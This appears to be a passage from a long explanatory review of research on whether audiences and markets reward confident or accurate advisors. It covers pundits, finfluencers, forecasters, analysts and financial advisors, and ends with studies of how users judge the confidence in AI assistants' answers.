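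The assumption about users is just as demanding. They must know how each assistant behaves, draw correct conclusions from what it tells them, and compare assistants by how useful they are. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is highly stylized, as is the assumption that companies reach an equilibrium in such a complex game. In one version of the model, users sometimes choose a worse action, but their mistakes are random and larger mistakes are less likely. The confidence heuristic produces mistakes that consistently favor confident advisors. If users overrate confident assistants, a company can win them by offering a more confident assistant instead of a more useful one.

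The same team examined markets with many different users in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026). If companies can tailor their assistants to each user, a similar guarantee holds for everyone. If each company must offer all users the same assistant, the assistants reveal almost nothing useful in some equilibria, because a company may withhold information from everyone to stop some users from acting on it. A stronger assumption about companies' aims and further conditions together restore the guarantee.

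### What the buyer has to observe

The four models disagree about how well markets discipline advisors mainly because they give buyers different things to see.

| Model | What the buyer observes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backus and Little, state validation | Whether the answer was right | Experts who do not know still guess |
| Backus and Little, difficulty validation | Whether the question was answerable | Experts admit ignorance if enough are competent and few questions are answerable |
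| Berk and van Binsbergen | A noisy signal of skill, read correctly | Charlatans remain, but prices allow for them |
| Iyidogan and Ozkes | Every error, as it happens | Firms check answers if users keep coming back |
| Collina and colleagues | How useful each assistant will be | Users do almost as well as with an ideal assistant, if companies' biases cancel |

If users can see errors, that is enough to discipline the reseller in Iyidogan and Ozkes's model, because it can prevent errors by spending money on checks, and losing a user costs it more than checking does. It isn't enough in Backus and Little's model, because an expert who doesn't know the answer can't buy one, and admitting this would damage his reputation as much as an error would. A firm that resells AI answers could face both problems. It may check whatever can be checked to avoid losing users, but when a question has no reliable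 answer, it will admit this only if users think no less of it for doing so.

A person who consults an AI assistant may see nothing in the table's middle column. A company that tests several assistants before buying is much closer to the buyer in Collina and colleagues' model, especially if it includes some questions it knows have no answer. But if it judges the answers by how convincing they sound, its position is much like that of Price and Stone's students.

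## Pundits and financial influencers: confidence, accuracy and audience size

The buyers in these models want good advice, but people who watch a pundit or follow a stock picker online may want something else, and they usually give attention rather than money. Researchers have compared accuracy with popularity among sports forecasters on Twitter, political experts, and people who post about shares on the site StockTwits. More accurate forecasters did not have much larger audiences in any of these groups. It is harder to establish whether more confident ones did.

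### Sports predictions on Twitter

In *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) asked why inaccurate pundits stay popular. One example was Jim Cramer, host of the television show *Mad Money*, who told viewers in March 2008 that the investment bank Bear Stearns was fine, about a week before it collapsed. They studied baseball instead of the stock market because a stock picker can always say that a prediction needs more time, while a game ends on a known date with a clear winner.

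Starting a week before the 2012 playoffs, Smith and Wooten collected every tweet that mentioned a team by name, nickname or city, more than a billion tweets. A program then searched for phrases that predicted a winner, skipping negative ones such as "will not destroy", and found 1.6 million predictions. Smith and Wooten used an existing ranking of verbs by strength to score confidence, so "the Bears will destroy the Dogs" counted as confident and "the Bears will beat the Dogs" did not.

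Smith and Wooten counted Twitter users as pundits if their profiles claimed sports expertise. They classed pundits whose identity Twitter had verified, mostly people in the media, as professionals and the rest as amateurs. They then estimated how follower counts varied with accuracy and confidence, adjusting for the account's age, how often it tweeted and how much it engaged with others.

| Pundits | Every prediction correct | Consistently confident |
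|---|---|---|
| Professional | about 3.5% more followers | almost 17% more |
| Amateur | 7% more | almost 20% more |

Pundits can use strong verbs in every prediction, but they can't predict every game correctly. If the relationship is linear, a professional who predicted 60% of games correctly instead of 50% would have only about 0.35% more followers, while one who used strong verbs in 60% of predictions instead of 50% would have about 1.7% more.

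Networks and newspapers decide which professional pundits the public sees, so a link between confidence and popularity among professionals could reflect producers' preferences rather than viewers'. Amateurs on Twitter don't need a producer's approval, yet confidence was associated with at least as many extra followers for them as for professionals. Smith and Wooten conclude that the demand for confidence comes from the public. Their result is evidence against blaming the networks alone, although television may have taught audiences what a pundit should sound like.

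These figures are correlations, and the timing makes them hard to interpret. The predictions covered a few weeks in 2012, but many of the accounts had been gathering followers for about three years. A pundit's tweets from October 2012 can help explain followers gained in 2010 only if the pundit was already writing the same way then. Popularity may also lead to confidence, if pundits with large audiences feel freer to boast.

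Luck probably hides some of the value of accuracy too. Suppose that pundits' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and that each makes 30 predictions. Luck alone would give their results a standard deviation of about 9 points, so only about a tenth of the variance in measured accuracy would reflect skill. If followers had worked out over several years who was good, one month's results would show only about a tenth of their response to accuracy. Verb choice is more habitual, so a month of tweets probably captures it better. The real gap between the effects of confidence and accuracy may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

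The measure of confidence is also crude. Someone who writes "destroy" is predicting a wide margin, which is different from being surer who will win, and may have chosen the word out of loyalty to a team or to be amusing. The program may also have misread some tweets. Smith and Wooten list six verified accounts, including ESPN's, whose percentages work out to 41 correct predictions out of 131, or 31%, which is worse than tossing a coin for each game should do. Perhaps these accounts repeated the same few bad picks, but the program may also have counted jokes or headlines as predictions.

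A ranking of verbs also cannot distinguish bluster from justified boldness. Smith and Wooten recall that the statistician Nate Silver gave Barack Obama a 75% chance of re-election in 2012 and, after a television pundit criticized the forecast, publicly offered to bet $1,000 for charity at even odds that Obama would win. Anyone who believes in a 75% chance should expect to come out ahead on that bet, so Silver sounded bold without exaggerating the probability.

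### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock could measure overconfidence more directly because he asked experts for probabilities. His book *Expert Political Judgment*, first published in 2005, describes a project that ran for almost 20 years. According to Jason Collins's notes on the book, each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10, so a rating of 7 meant 70%. Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is much the same as resolution.

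Accounts of the project differ on its size because they count different things. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), from Tetlock's own team, reports about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, and the online magazine Cato Unbound reports about 28,000. Another common figure, 82,361, is the number of separate probabilities. Each question had three, so there were about 27,500 questions, which is close to the lower counts.

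The main finding was that experts were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. In a newspaper article, he described much larger errors in forecasts about the next ten years by optimists ("boomsters") and pessimists ("doomsters"). Boomsters gave rosy scenarios an average probability of 65%, but these came true 15% of the time. Doomsters gave bleak scenarios an average probability of 70%, and these came true 12% of the time.

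A boomster who said 65% every time would score 0.378 under the formula that Yates gives for the Brier score, and a doomster who said 70% every time would score 0.442. Someone who answered "50%" to everything would score 0.25, which is better than both.

According to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, the project's experts predicted better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although writers often cite the project as proof that experts do no better. The paper says the experts struggled to outperform specialists from other fields, and to beat simple projections from past rates on matters such as changes of leader. Most of the questions looked one, three or five years ahead, so the project also didn't show that longer forecasts are hopeless.

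Experts' accuracy depended on how they thought. Tetlock used the term "hedgehogs" for those who explained events through one big idea, such as Marxism or free markets, and "foxes" for those who drew on many ideas. Foxes used words like "but" and "however" to limit their claims. They had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs, though formal statistical models outperformed both, according to Cato Unbound.

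Tetlock also found that experts who thought in a more balanced way tended to be less overconfident (a correlation of .37) and less in the limelight (.28). These correlations are moderate at best, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Thinking style statistically accounts for about 14% of the variation in overconfidence and 8% of the variation in prominence, so there can still be many famous experts who think in a balanced way and many obscure ones who don't.

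If thinking style were the only connection between overconfidence and fame, the correlation between them would be roughly .37 × .28, or about .10. It could be higher if overconfidence attracts attention for other reasons. Louis Menand's review, *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock as saying that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who got far less public attention, so the link does seem to exist.

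Tetlock warns that causation between fame and overconfidence surely runs in both directions. Overconfident experts may be more quotable, but they may also be more eager to appear on television, and fame might make experts surer of their own judgment. A producer who wants better guests can invite less quotable people if quotability is the problem, but invitations alone may not be enough if the most careful experts don't want to appear.

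In the interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock asks listeners to imagine a producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. One predicts a fundamentalist coup within a couple of years. The other describes forces on both sides and concludes that not much is likely to change. The first expert makes better television, although the second will be right in most years. The first expert's advantage comes from the drama of the prediction as well as from confidence, so an expert who was 98% sure that nothing would happen still might not be invited back.

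Tetlock emphasizes the media's taste for confident experts, while Smith and Wooten emphasize the public's. The explanations are compatible, since a producer whose job depends on ratings has to guess what viewers want. In his newspaper article, Tetlock adds that experts who claim too much are rarely penalized for being wrong, which he blames partly on the lack of a widely trusted scorekeeper.

### Stock pickers on StockTwits

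In *Finfluencers*, Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) used stock prices to judge the advice of financial influencers on StockTwits, where anyone can post opinions about shares without an editor checking them. The researchers had 72 million posts by more than 29,000 authors.

Software from the financial data company Bloomberg classified each post as positive, negative or neutral about a stock. Kakhbod and colleagues then compared the stock's return over the next 20 trading days with the return predicted by its exposure to common market factors. An author gained credit for praising a stock that beat this predicted return or criticizing one that fell short of it.

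Many authors had too few posts for their results to separate skill from luck. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to estimate how many authors gave advice of positive, zero or negative value. They estimated that 28% were skilled, 17% were unskilled and 55% were "antiskilled", meaning that their advice had negative value. Following the antiskilled authors' advice would typically have earned about 2.3 percentage points a month less than the benchmark.

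The split depends on how long the researchers wait before scoring the advice. When they wait one day instead of 20, the same model estimates that 54% of authors have zero skill, 18% have positive skill and 28% have negative skill. Kakhbod and colleagues think the longer period distinguishes authors better. Skilled authors are still a minority in the one-day results, but those results don't support the claim that most authors give harmful advice.

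Skilled authors had fewer followers. The researchers counted followers in February 2018, after the posts in their sample, so readers had already had a chance to unfollow authors whose advice went wrong. Among 18,770 authors who had posted before 2016, the more skilled ones were also no more likely to remain active afterwards, though bad advisors should have dropped out if reputation worked well in this market.

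Authors with 1% more posts had about 0.7% more followers, so doubling the number of posts went with roughly two thirds more followers. Frequent posters were also less likely to be skilled, which may explain much of the gap in followers between skilled and unskilled authors. The most active authors tended to be too optimistic and to post most around price peaks.

The researchers did not measure expressed confidence, which is different from optimism and activity. An author who writes "I might be wrong, but I like this stock" is optimistic but hesitant. Bloomberg's data include a "confidence level" for each post, but this estimates how likely the software's classification of the post is to be correct. Kakhbod and colleagues suggest that prolific authors may be more confident, but they didn't test this. Their study is therefore strong evidence that an advice market can fail to reward accuracy,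 but weak evidence that it rewards confidence.

Most of the people in the study had too few followers to be called influencers in the usual sense. The average author had about 1,000 followers, but half had ten or fewer, and one had almost 490,000. A large audience could itself make an author's advice look bad. If thousands of followers buy a stock as soon as the author praises it, they may push the price too high, and the later fall will count against the author. This effect can't explain the poor results of authors with ten followers or fewer.

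Sites that choose their contributors may do better. Kakhbod and colleagues contrast StockTwits with Seeking Alpha, which publishes articles by selected authors. Chukwuma Dim found in 2022 that 56% of those authors predicted returns correctly, twice the skilled share on StockTwits. Selection may not fully explain the gap, because Dim used a different statistical model, which Kakhbod and colleagues think would misclassify many StockTwits authors. Better analysts may also prefer to write long articles wherever they publish. Kakhbod and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper by Maud Goutte in which StockTwits users outperformed those on Seeking Alpha. The comparison suggests that screening contributors helps but doesn't show by how much.

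### Whether audiences want accuracy

These audiences may not be making a mistake. Someone who follows a loud baseball fan may want a laugh, and someone who follows a cheerful stock picker may want the company of people who own the same shares. A pundit who is often wrong but always entertaining satisfies such an audience. Popularity would then not be evidence of the confidence heuristic, because people could enjoy confident pundits without believing them.

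Some of the evidence supports this. The Swiss Finance Institute's *Finfluencers under the Microscope* (2026), an account of the StockTwits research, concludes that frequent, entertaining engagement seemed to matter most for popularity. In a 2023 version of their paper, Kakhbod and colleagues attributed followings to homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people. They also cited a study in which investors who called themselves bulls or bears mostly followed others of the same kind.

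People may prefer advisors who agree with them because they enjoy hearing their own opinions, or because they take agreement as a sign that an advisor is well informed, as participants in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments seem to have done. In the second case, they want accurate advice but are using a poor guide to it.

Other evidence suggests that at least some followers want more than entertainment. In *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, Hull and Qi studied actual investment decisions in four Nordic countries. Investors tended to follow influencers with high Sharpe ratios, meaning high returns relative to risk. They also favored influencers who traded often, which resembles the StockTwits result. These influencers significantly affected what their followers bought and how much they traded.

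Messages can also spread without excitement. Babolmorad, Bossaerts and Massoud (2025), in *Viral but Vanishing*, found that professionals on investment sites such as StockTwits tended to avoid partisan or emotional content, yet were more than four times as likely as regular users to write a viral post. Readers may have been responding to the professionals' credentials. The professionals' activity fell sharply after 2018, which the researchers attribute to pressure from the US securities regulator.

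Entertainment and advice are also hard to keep apart. A viewer may tune in to a stock picker for fun, remember a tip, and buy the shares a week later. Tetlock argues that even people who value accuracy can't easily tell that they are giving it up when they switch from a dull fox to a charismatic hedgehog. He wants public scores for pundits so that audiences can see how much accuracy they give up for entertainment or party loyalty, and he hopes the scores would make pundits humbler.

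Such scores would help to show what audiences want. If people follow confident pundits because they think those pundits are usually right, some should leave when they see a poor record, but few should if they follow them for entertainment. The behavior of StockTwits users doesn't settle this. Kakhbod and colleagues argue that users could have identified better authors from their posting habits and either failed to or chose not to. But even a statistical analysis of millions of posts identified fewer than 3% of authors as unambiguously skilled, so users who followed unskilled authors may still have cared about accuracy.

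A platform could also change which authors it promotes, an approach that doesn't depend on followers caring about accuracy. Kakhbod and colleagues simulated this with one good author and one bad one. New users choose between them based partly on the quality of their advice and partly on their visibility, which grows with the square of each author's following. The researchers assumed that the bad author gains more from each follower and so works harder at getting attention.

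If a good author and a bad author each start with 1,000 followers, about 40% of new users choose the good one under Kakhbod and colleagues' formulas. If the platform tracks quality and doubles the weight of the good author's visibility, that share rises to about 57%. Halving the weight of the bad author's visibility instead has the same effect. The researchers say the first policy would barely slow the bad author's growth, but under their formulas each new user chooses one author or the other, so any increase in the good author's share reduces the bad author's share by the same amount.

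Kakhbod and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration instead of estimating them from StockTwits, so the simulation can't predict how well such a policy would work. In the simulation, the good author's advice is worth 1.5 to a follower and the bad author's is worth 1, while the good author's visibility is worth 20,000 and the bad author's is worth 30,000. Even if track records showed followers exactly who was good, they would choose almost as they did before. The platform could change the outcome by promoting better authors, but the researchers warn that bad authors might respond by posting more, and that harsh penalties could drive those authors' fans to another site.

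## Professions that record forecasts and misconduct

Tetlock wants public scores for pundits, and several professions already have something similar. The US weather service has published rain probabilities since 1965, a database holds stock analysts' earnings forecasts, and anyone can look up a US financial advisor's record of misconduct. Some of these people have lost their jobs because of a bad record, but many have found new ones, and some good records are mostly luck.

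### Rain forecasts

Weather forecasters also once had a reason to overstate their certainty. In *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, Glenn Stallard of the Philadelphia weather office complained that forecasters too often predicted a definite rain or no rain to avoid criticism, even when they couldn't do so accurately. Vague words were little better, since some forecasters used "chance" to mean 50% and others to mean less than 20%. A National Weather Service memorandum favored numerical probabilities partly because users could record and evaluate them.

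The US weather service adopted probability forecasts of precipitation nationwide in 1965. In *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, Murphy and Winkler (1973) explain that the official figure is the chance of at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a given point, generally the official rain gauge. A forecast for tonight therefore has a clear yes-or-no outcome by morning. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities for rain and temperature.

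Forecasters did worse on questions they did not usually answer. Between November 1972 and March 1973, 14 forecasters in St. Louis estimated the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the area. The chance for the whole area can't be lower than the chance at any one gauge, but on 59 of 770 occasions the forecasters said it was. On another 685 they gave the area the same chance as the gauge with the highest chance, which is right only if any rain in the area is sure to reach that gauge. Their estimates for single points, which were part of their daily work, were much more consistent with one another.

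Forecasters had clearly improved on the overconfident rain forecasts that Brier tabulated. Scoring may not be the only reason, because by the 1970s they also had computer guidance. They worked for a public service, so they did not have to compete for customers with rivals who sounded more confident. Murphy and Winkler's results therefore suggest that advisors can learn to be well calibrated, but not that candid advisors will beat overconfident ones in a market.

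### The Good Judgment Project

Political forecasters usually wait much longer than a night to learn whether they were right, and those in Tetlock's early research were overconfident. Tetlock later worked with Don Moore, who ran the weight-guessing markets, on the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years.

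The agency wrote questions that would have an unambiguous answer, usually within a year, such as whether a particular cardinal would be the next pope. Forecasters gave a probability for every possible outcome and could revise it as often as they liked. The researchers graded each day's forecast with the Brier score and displayed rankings. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

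The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training covered how to use probabilities, warned against overconfidence, and included a quiz in which people stated their confidence and then saw how accurate they were.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
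| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

An hour of training halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, and the benefit lasted throughout the year. The effect of scoring is less clear, because everyone was scored. Even the untrained forecasters who worked alone were far better calibrated than Tetlock's earlier experts, but the questions and the people were also different. Calibration improved over a tournament year, as expected if people learn from their scores, but forecasters with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one.

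These forecasters were least reliable when they were most certain. They expressed complete certainty in about 8% of forecasts, and only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made at 95% confidence. Moore and colleagues compare people who made extreme forecasts soon after a question opened to batters swinging for a home run. The rankings may have encouraged such forecasts, since a forecaster who wants to come first has a reason to gamble.

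The scoring rules removed one incentive to guess. Anyone who skipped a question got the median score of the others in their group, so answering was worthwhile only for people who expected to beat that score. Backus and Little's experts guess because admitting ignorance damages their reputation, but tournament participants who admitted it by skipping a question scored no worse than a typical member of their group.

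Forecasters also rated their own expertise on each question, but these ratings had little relation to accuracy or calibration. A client would therefore have learned almost nothing about whom to trust by asking forecasters how much they knew.

### Stock analysts

The tournament had no paying clients, but stock analysts work for brokerage firms that profit from their advice. Analysts forecast how much companies will earn, and anyone can check their accuracy within months. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) used a database of 12,336 analysts at 619 US brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000 to find out whether accurate analysts had better careers.

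They ranked each analyst's accuracy against that of others who covered the same company, because some companies are harder to predict than others. They then averaged these ranks over three years. An analyst counted as optimistic if their forecasts were often above the other analysts' average. Moving to one of the ten most prestigious firms counted as a promotion, and leaving one for a lesser firm counted as a demotion. In a typical year, 2.7% of experienced analysts at lesser firms moved up and 7.8% of those at prestigious firms moved down.

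| Analysts | Chance of moving up | Chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate 10% | 52% lower | 62% higher |
| Most accurate 10% | 41% higher | 32% lower (not statistically significant) |
| Most optimistic 10% | 90% higher | 38% lower |

The comparisons for optimism adjust for accuracy. Accuracy did help analysts' careers, contrary to what some critics of Wall Street had claimed, but optimism seems to have done more to help them move up. Hong and Kubik think this is because optimistic analysts help sell shares, which brings in trading commissions and pleases companies that might hire the firm's investment bankers.

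Two further results support this explanation. Poor accuracy was less likely to lead to a demotion when the analyst covered more companies that the analyst's own firm had recently helped take public. It also mattered less during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Before 1996, being among the least accurate 10% raised the chance of a demotion by 8.1 percentage points, and afterwards by only 4.6. The reward for optimism seems to have grown over the same period, but that change could be due to chance.

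Fame also helped protect analysts from demotion. *Institutional Investor* magazine polls fund managers every year and names the best analysts "All-Americans". Poor accuracy raised the chance of a demotion by 1.6 percentage points for analysts who had won this title the year before, compared with 5.2 points for other analysts. A well-known analyst may attract business even when their forecasts are poor.

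The database can't show whether an analyst was overconfident, because optimism is not the same as confidence and the database contains only single figures, with no record of how sure the analyst was. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus, even after adjusting for accuracy. An inexperienced analyst could therefore be safer repeating what others say, which makes agreement among analysts less informative for clients.

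### Financial advisors with misconduct records

Clients in the United States can look up a financial advisor's record on BrokerCheck, a free public database run by the industry's self-regulatory body. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used it to study misconduct across the industry, counting only disclosures that indicated wrongdoing, such as regulatory offenses, criminal offenses and disputes resolved in the customer's favor. About 7% of advisors had such a record, and about a third of those were repeat offenders.

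Employers respond to misconduct. In the working-paper version, which covers about 1.2 million advisors between 2005 and 2015, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) report that about half of advisors who committed misconduct left their firm by the following year, compared with 19% of other advisors. Costlier misconduct made leaving more likely. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*, roughly 75% of all advisors who commit misconduct still work in the industry the following year.

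The new job tends to be at a firm that pays less, employs more people with misconduct records, and is less likely to fire anyone for a new offense. Egan and colleagues describe this as matching between advisors and firms. About one advisor in 36 had a misconduct record at USAA Financial Advisors, compared with more than one in seven at Oppenheimer & Co.

Clients could protect themselves to some extent by looking advisors up. Past offenders are five times as likely as the average advisor to commit new misconduct. If they are 7% of advisors, they account for about 0.07 × 5 = 35% of new misconduct, and a client who avoided them would face a risk of

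(1 − 0.35) ÷ 0.93 ≈ 0.70

times the average. A free search would therefore cut the risk by about 30%, although most new misconduct would still come from advisors with clean records.

Egan and colleagues suggest that offenders stay in business because some clients don't know that the records exist or can't interpret them. Some firms can then specialize in these clients, while others use a clean reputation to attract more sophisticated clients. Misconduct is more common at firms that serve ordinary retail investors, and in counties with older and less educated populations. This pattern fits their explanation, but they acknowledge that it is not conclusive, and they did not observe whether clients checked the records.

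BrokerCheck can help a client avoid a dishonest advisor because it records wrongdoing. But it doesn't record forecasts, so an honest advisor who confidently recommends poor investments may still have a clean record.

### Records that reward luck

Even a record of forecasts can mislead clients who remember only the most impressive ones. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Denrell and Fang support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts published in *The Wall Street Journal*.

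The newspaper surveyed about 50 economists every six months on matters such as inflation and unemployment. Denrell and Fang took the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction, according to RealClearMarkets' *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). In an interview reposted in Marotta On Money's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020), Denrell said that the forecaster with the most correct extreme predictions had the worst overall record by far.

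This happens because forecasters who overreact to weak evidence make more extreme predictions, so they get more of them right. Suppose a crash occurs in 5 out of 100 quarters. A bold forecaster predicts 40 crashes and gets 3 right, while a cautious one predicts 2 and gets 1 right. The bold forecaster can advertise three times as many successes, but has made 39 errors (37 false alarms and 2 missed crashes), compared with the cautious forecaster's 5 (1 false alarm and 4 missed crashes).

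The interviewer objected that a single success in the stock market can bring huge gains. This is a fair point, because some errors cost more than others. If missing a crash costs *k* times as much as preparing for one that never comes, the bold forecaster's errors cost 37 + 2*k* and the cautious one's cost 1 + 4*k*. The bold forecaster is the better guide only if *k* exceeds 18. Denrell replied that someone who relied heavily on the person with the big success would probably not gain overall.

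Employers may also give too much credit for a single success. Hong and Kubik found that analysts with one extremely good result were slightly more likely to move up than their average accuracy would predict, perhaps because the result got them noticed.

People may be impressed by a run of successes even when they know no skill is possible. In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014) asked 378 students in Thailand and Singapore to bet on five coin tosses. The students supplied the coins, and a different volunteer made each toss. Each student had five sealed envelopes, each containing a prediction for one toss. They could pay 10 tokens to open an envelope before betting or open it for free afterwards.

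The researchers distributed the predictions so that, at each toss, about half of the students who had seen only correct predictions would see another. This guaranteed that a few would see four correct predictions in a row, however the coins landed. Excluding the 55 students who bought the first prediction, the share who paid for the next prediction was about 9% after one correct prediction and 43% after four. Among students who had seen both right and wrong predictions, the share who paid never exceeded about 4%.

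The 43% figure is imprecise because it comes from at most 23 people, but the share rose after every round. Most buyers then bet on the outcome predicted in the envelope. Students who did better on a test of probability did not respond significantly less to a winning streak. A prediction cost at most a tenth of a student's starting tokens, and some students may have bought one out of curiosity, but curiosity would not explain why so few bought one after mixed results.

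In a large market, some forecasters will have winning streaks by chance. If 1,000 stock pickers guess at random whether the market will rise or fall each month, about 62 of them will be right four times in a row, and one will probably be right ten times in a row. Clients who hear only from that one may think they have found an expert.

### How long a record has to be

Suppose a client wants to know whether an advisor is right 60% of the time or only 55%. A standard test might allow a 5% risk of crediting a 55% advisor with greater skill and a 20% risk of failing to recognize a 60% advisor. The number of forecasts it needs is about

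[(1.645 × √(0.55 × 0.45) + 0.842 × √(0.60 × 0.40)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 606

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the two risks, the square roots measure how much luck affects each forecast, and 0.05 is the difference in skill. Larger differences are much easier to detect.

| Advisor's true hit rate, tested against 55% | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 606 |
| 65% | 149 |
| 75% | 35 |

Comparing two advisors with each other takes longer, because luck affects both records. If they were predicting different events, it would take about 1,200 forecasts from each to tell an advisor who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 55% of the time.

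The forecasters in St. Louis averaged 55 sets of forecasts in five months, so they would need about four and a half years to reach 600. Hong and Kubik's analysts covered about nine companies a year, so at one annual earnings forecast per company they would need more than 60 years to reach 600. Fewer would be enough, because an earnings forecast provides more information than a yes-or-no prediction, but the average analyst stayed in the database for only about four years. This may be one reason the least accurate analysts stood out while those in the middle had similar chances of a demotion. By contrast, an AI model can answer hundreds of benchmark questions in an afternoon.

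These calculations also assume that each forecast is a separate test. An analyst who recommends 600 technology stocks during a boom is largely making one prediction 600 times. If the results of any two forecasts have a correlation of *r*, then *n* forecasts contain only as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 600 forecasts are worth about 10. More forecasts of the same kind would hardly help, because the total can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which is also 10 in this case.

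Gross overconfidence is much easier to detect than a small difference in skill. Suppose an advisor claims to be 95% sure of each forecast but is right only 70% of the time. A client who dismisses anyone with three or more errors in ten forecasts has a 62% chance of catching this advisor, and only about a 1% chance of wrongly dismissing one who really is right 95% of the time. If the client instead waits for 20 forecasts and dismisses anyone with four or more errors, the chance of catching the overconfident advisor rises to 89%, while the chance of wrongly dismissing the accurate one stays below 2%.

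Price and Stone's students may have had enough information to recognize that their extreme advisor was overconfident. That advisor was wrong about roughly 6 of 24 stocks. If the advisor claimed about 90% confidence each time, someone who deserved that confidence would have about a 3% chance of making so many errors. The students could have noticed this by counting the errors and comparing them with the two or three expected at that confidence. Most of them still preferred this advisor despite having that evidence.

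### When records change who succeeds

A record can show overconfidence only if advisors say how sure they are before the outcome is known, and if everyone can tell whether the event happened. Rain forecasts and tournament forecasts meet this condition. Analysts' earnings forecasts meet it only in part, because they can be checked for accuracy but not for overconfidence. The outcome must also be known while the advisor is still in business, and someone other than the advisor must record both failures and successes.

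Clients then need to see the results in a form they can use. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Yuan Chang Leong and Jamil Zaki describe three experiments in which people predicted the price of a fictional stock with help from advisors whose accuracy was above, at, or below chance. People kept overestimating the advisors even after using them many times. They started with expectations that were too high, then gave too little weight to contrary evidence.

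Telling participants at the start how good each advisor was removed this bias. Showing them star ratings from earlier participants made it worse, because those participants had also been too generous. Leong and Zaki therefore recommend publishing figures on advisors' performance. Customer ratings mostly record how clients felt about the advice, and overconfident advisors can score well on them.

Published figures will help only if the people who choose advisors care most about accuracy. The brokerage firms in Hong and Kubik's study could compare analysts' forecasts with actual earnings and had the expertise to interpret the results, but they also wanted analysts who would help sell shares. The investors who relied on those analysts had different interests from the firms.

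It must also be hard for advisors with bad records to find clients elsewhere. If half of offenders lose their jobs and 44% of those find another in the industry within a year, only about 28% of offenders are out of the industry a year later. Halving the rehiring rate would raise that to 39%, even if no firm became stricter with its own staff. Firms that hire offenders have little reason to stop as long as their clients don't check advisors' records.

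## How people respond to confident and mistaken AI assistants

A client can look up a US financial advisor's misconduct record, but someone who asks an AI assistant a question usually has little to judge except the answer. Whether an assistant gains by sounding sure therefore depends on whether users rely more on answers that sound certain and whether they rely less on the assistant after it makes mistakes. Researchers have mostly studied these questions in separate experiments.

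### What models know and what users think they know

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words, so researchers can give it a multiple-choice question and read off the probability it assigns to each option. Users normally see only the wording of the answer, not this internal confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much users can learn from that wording.

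The researchers used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. In the first experiments, 122 people read a model's answers to exam or trivia questions, with its usual explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They overestimated how accurate the answers were. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject did no better.

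The choice of questions may explain part of this gap. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' internal confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63% of them. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time may be correct about everyday questions and still look far too trusting on this set.

Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is harder to explain by the choice of questions. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' usual explanations conveyed little of the information in their internal probabilities.

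In further experiments, the researchers prompted the models to write explanations that sounded "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and 179 people read them. People thought an answer was more likely to be right when its explanation sounded surer, whichever model had written it. They also thought so when the explanation was longer, although the extra length didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

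Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. There, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their decisions were no more accurate. Participants who gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

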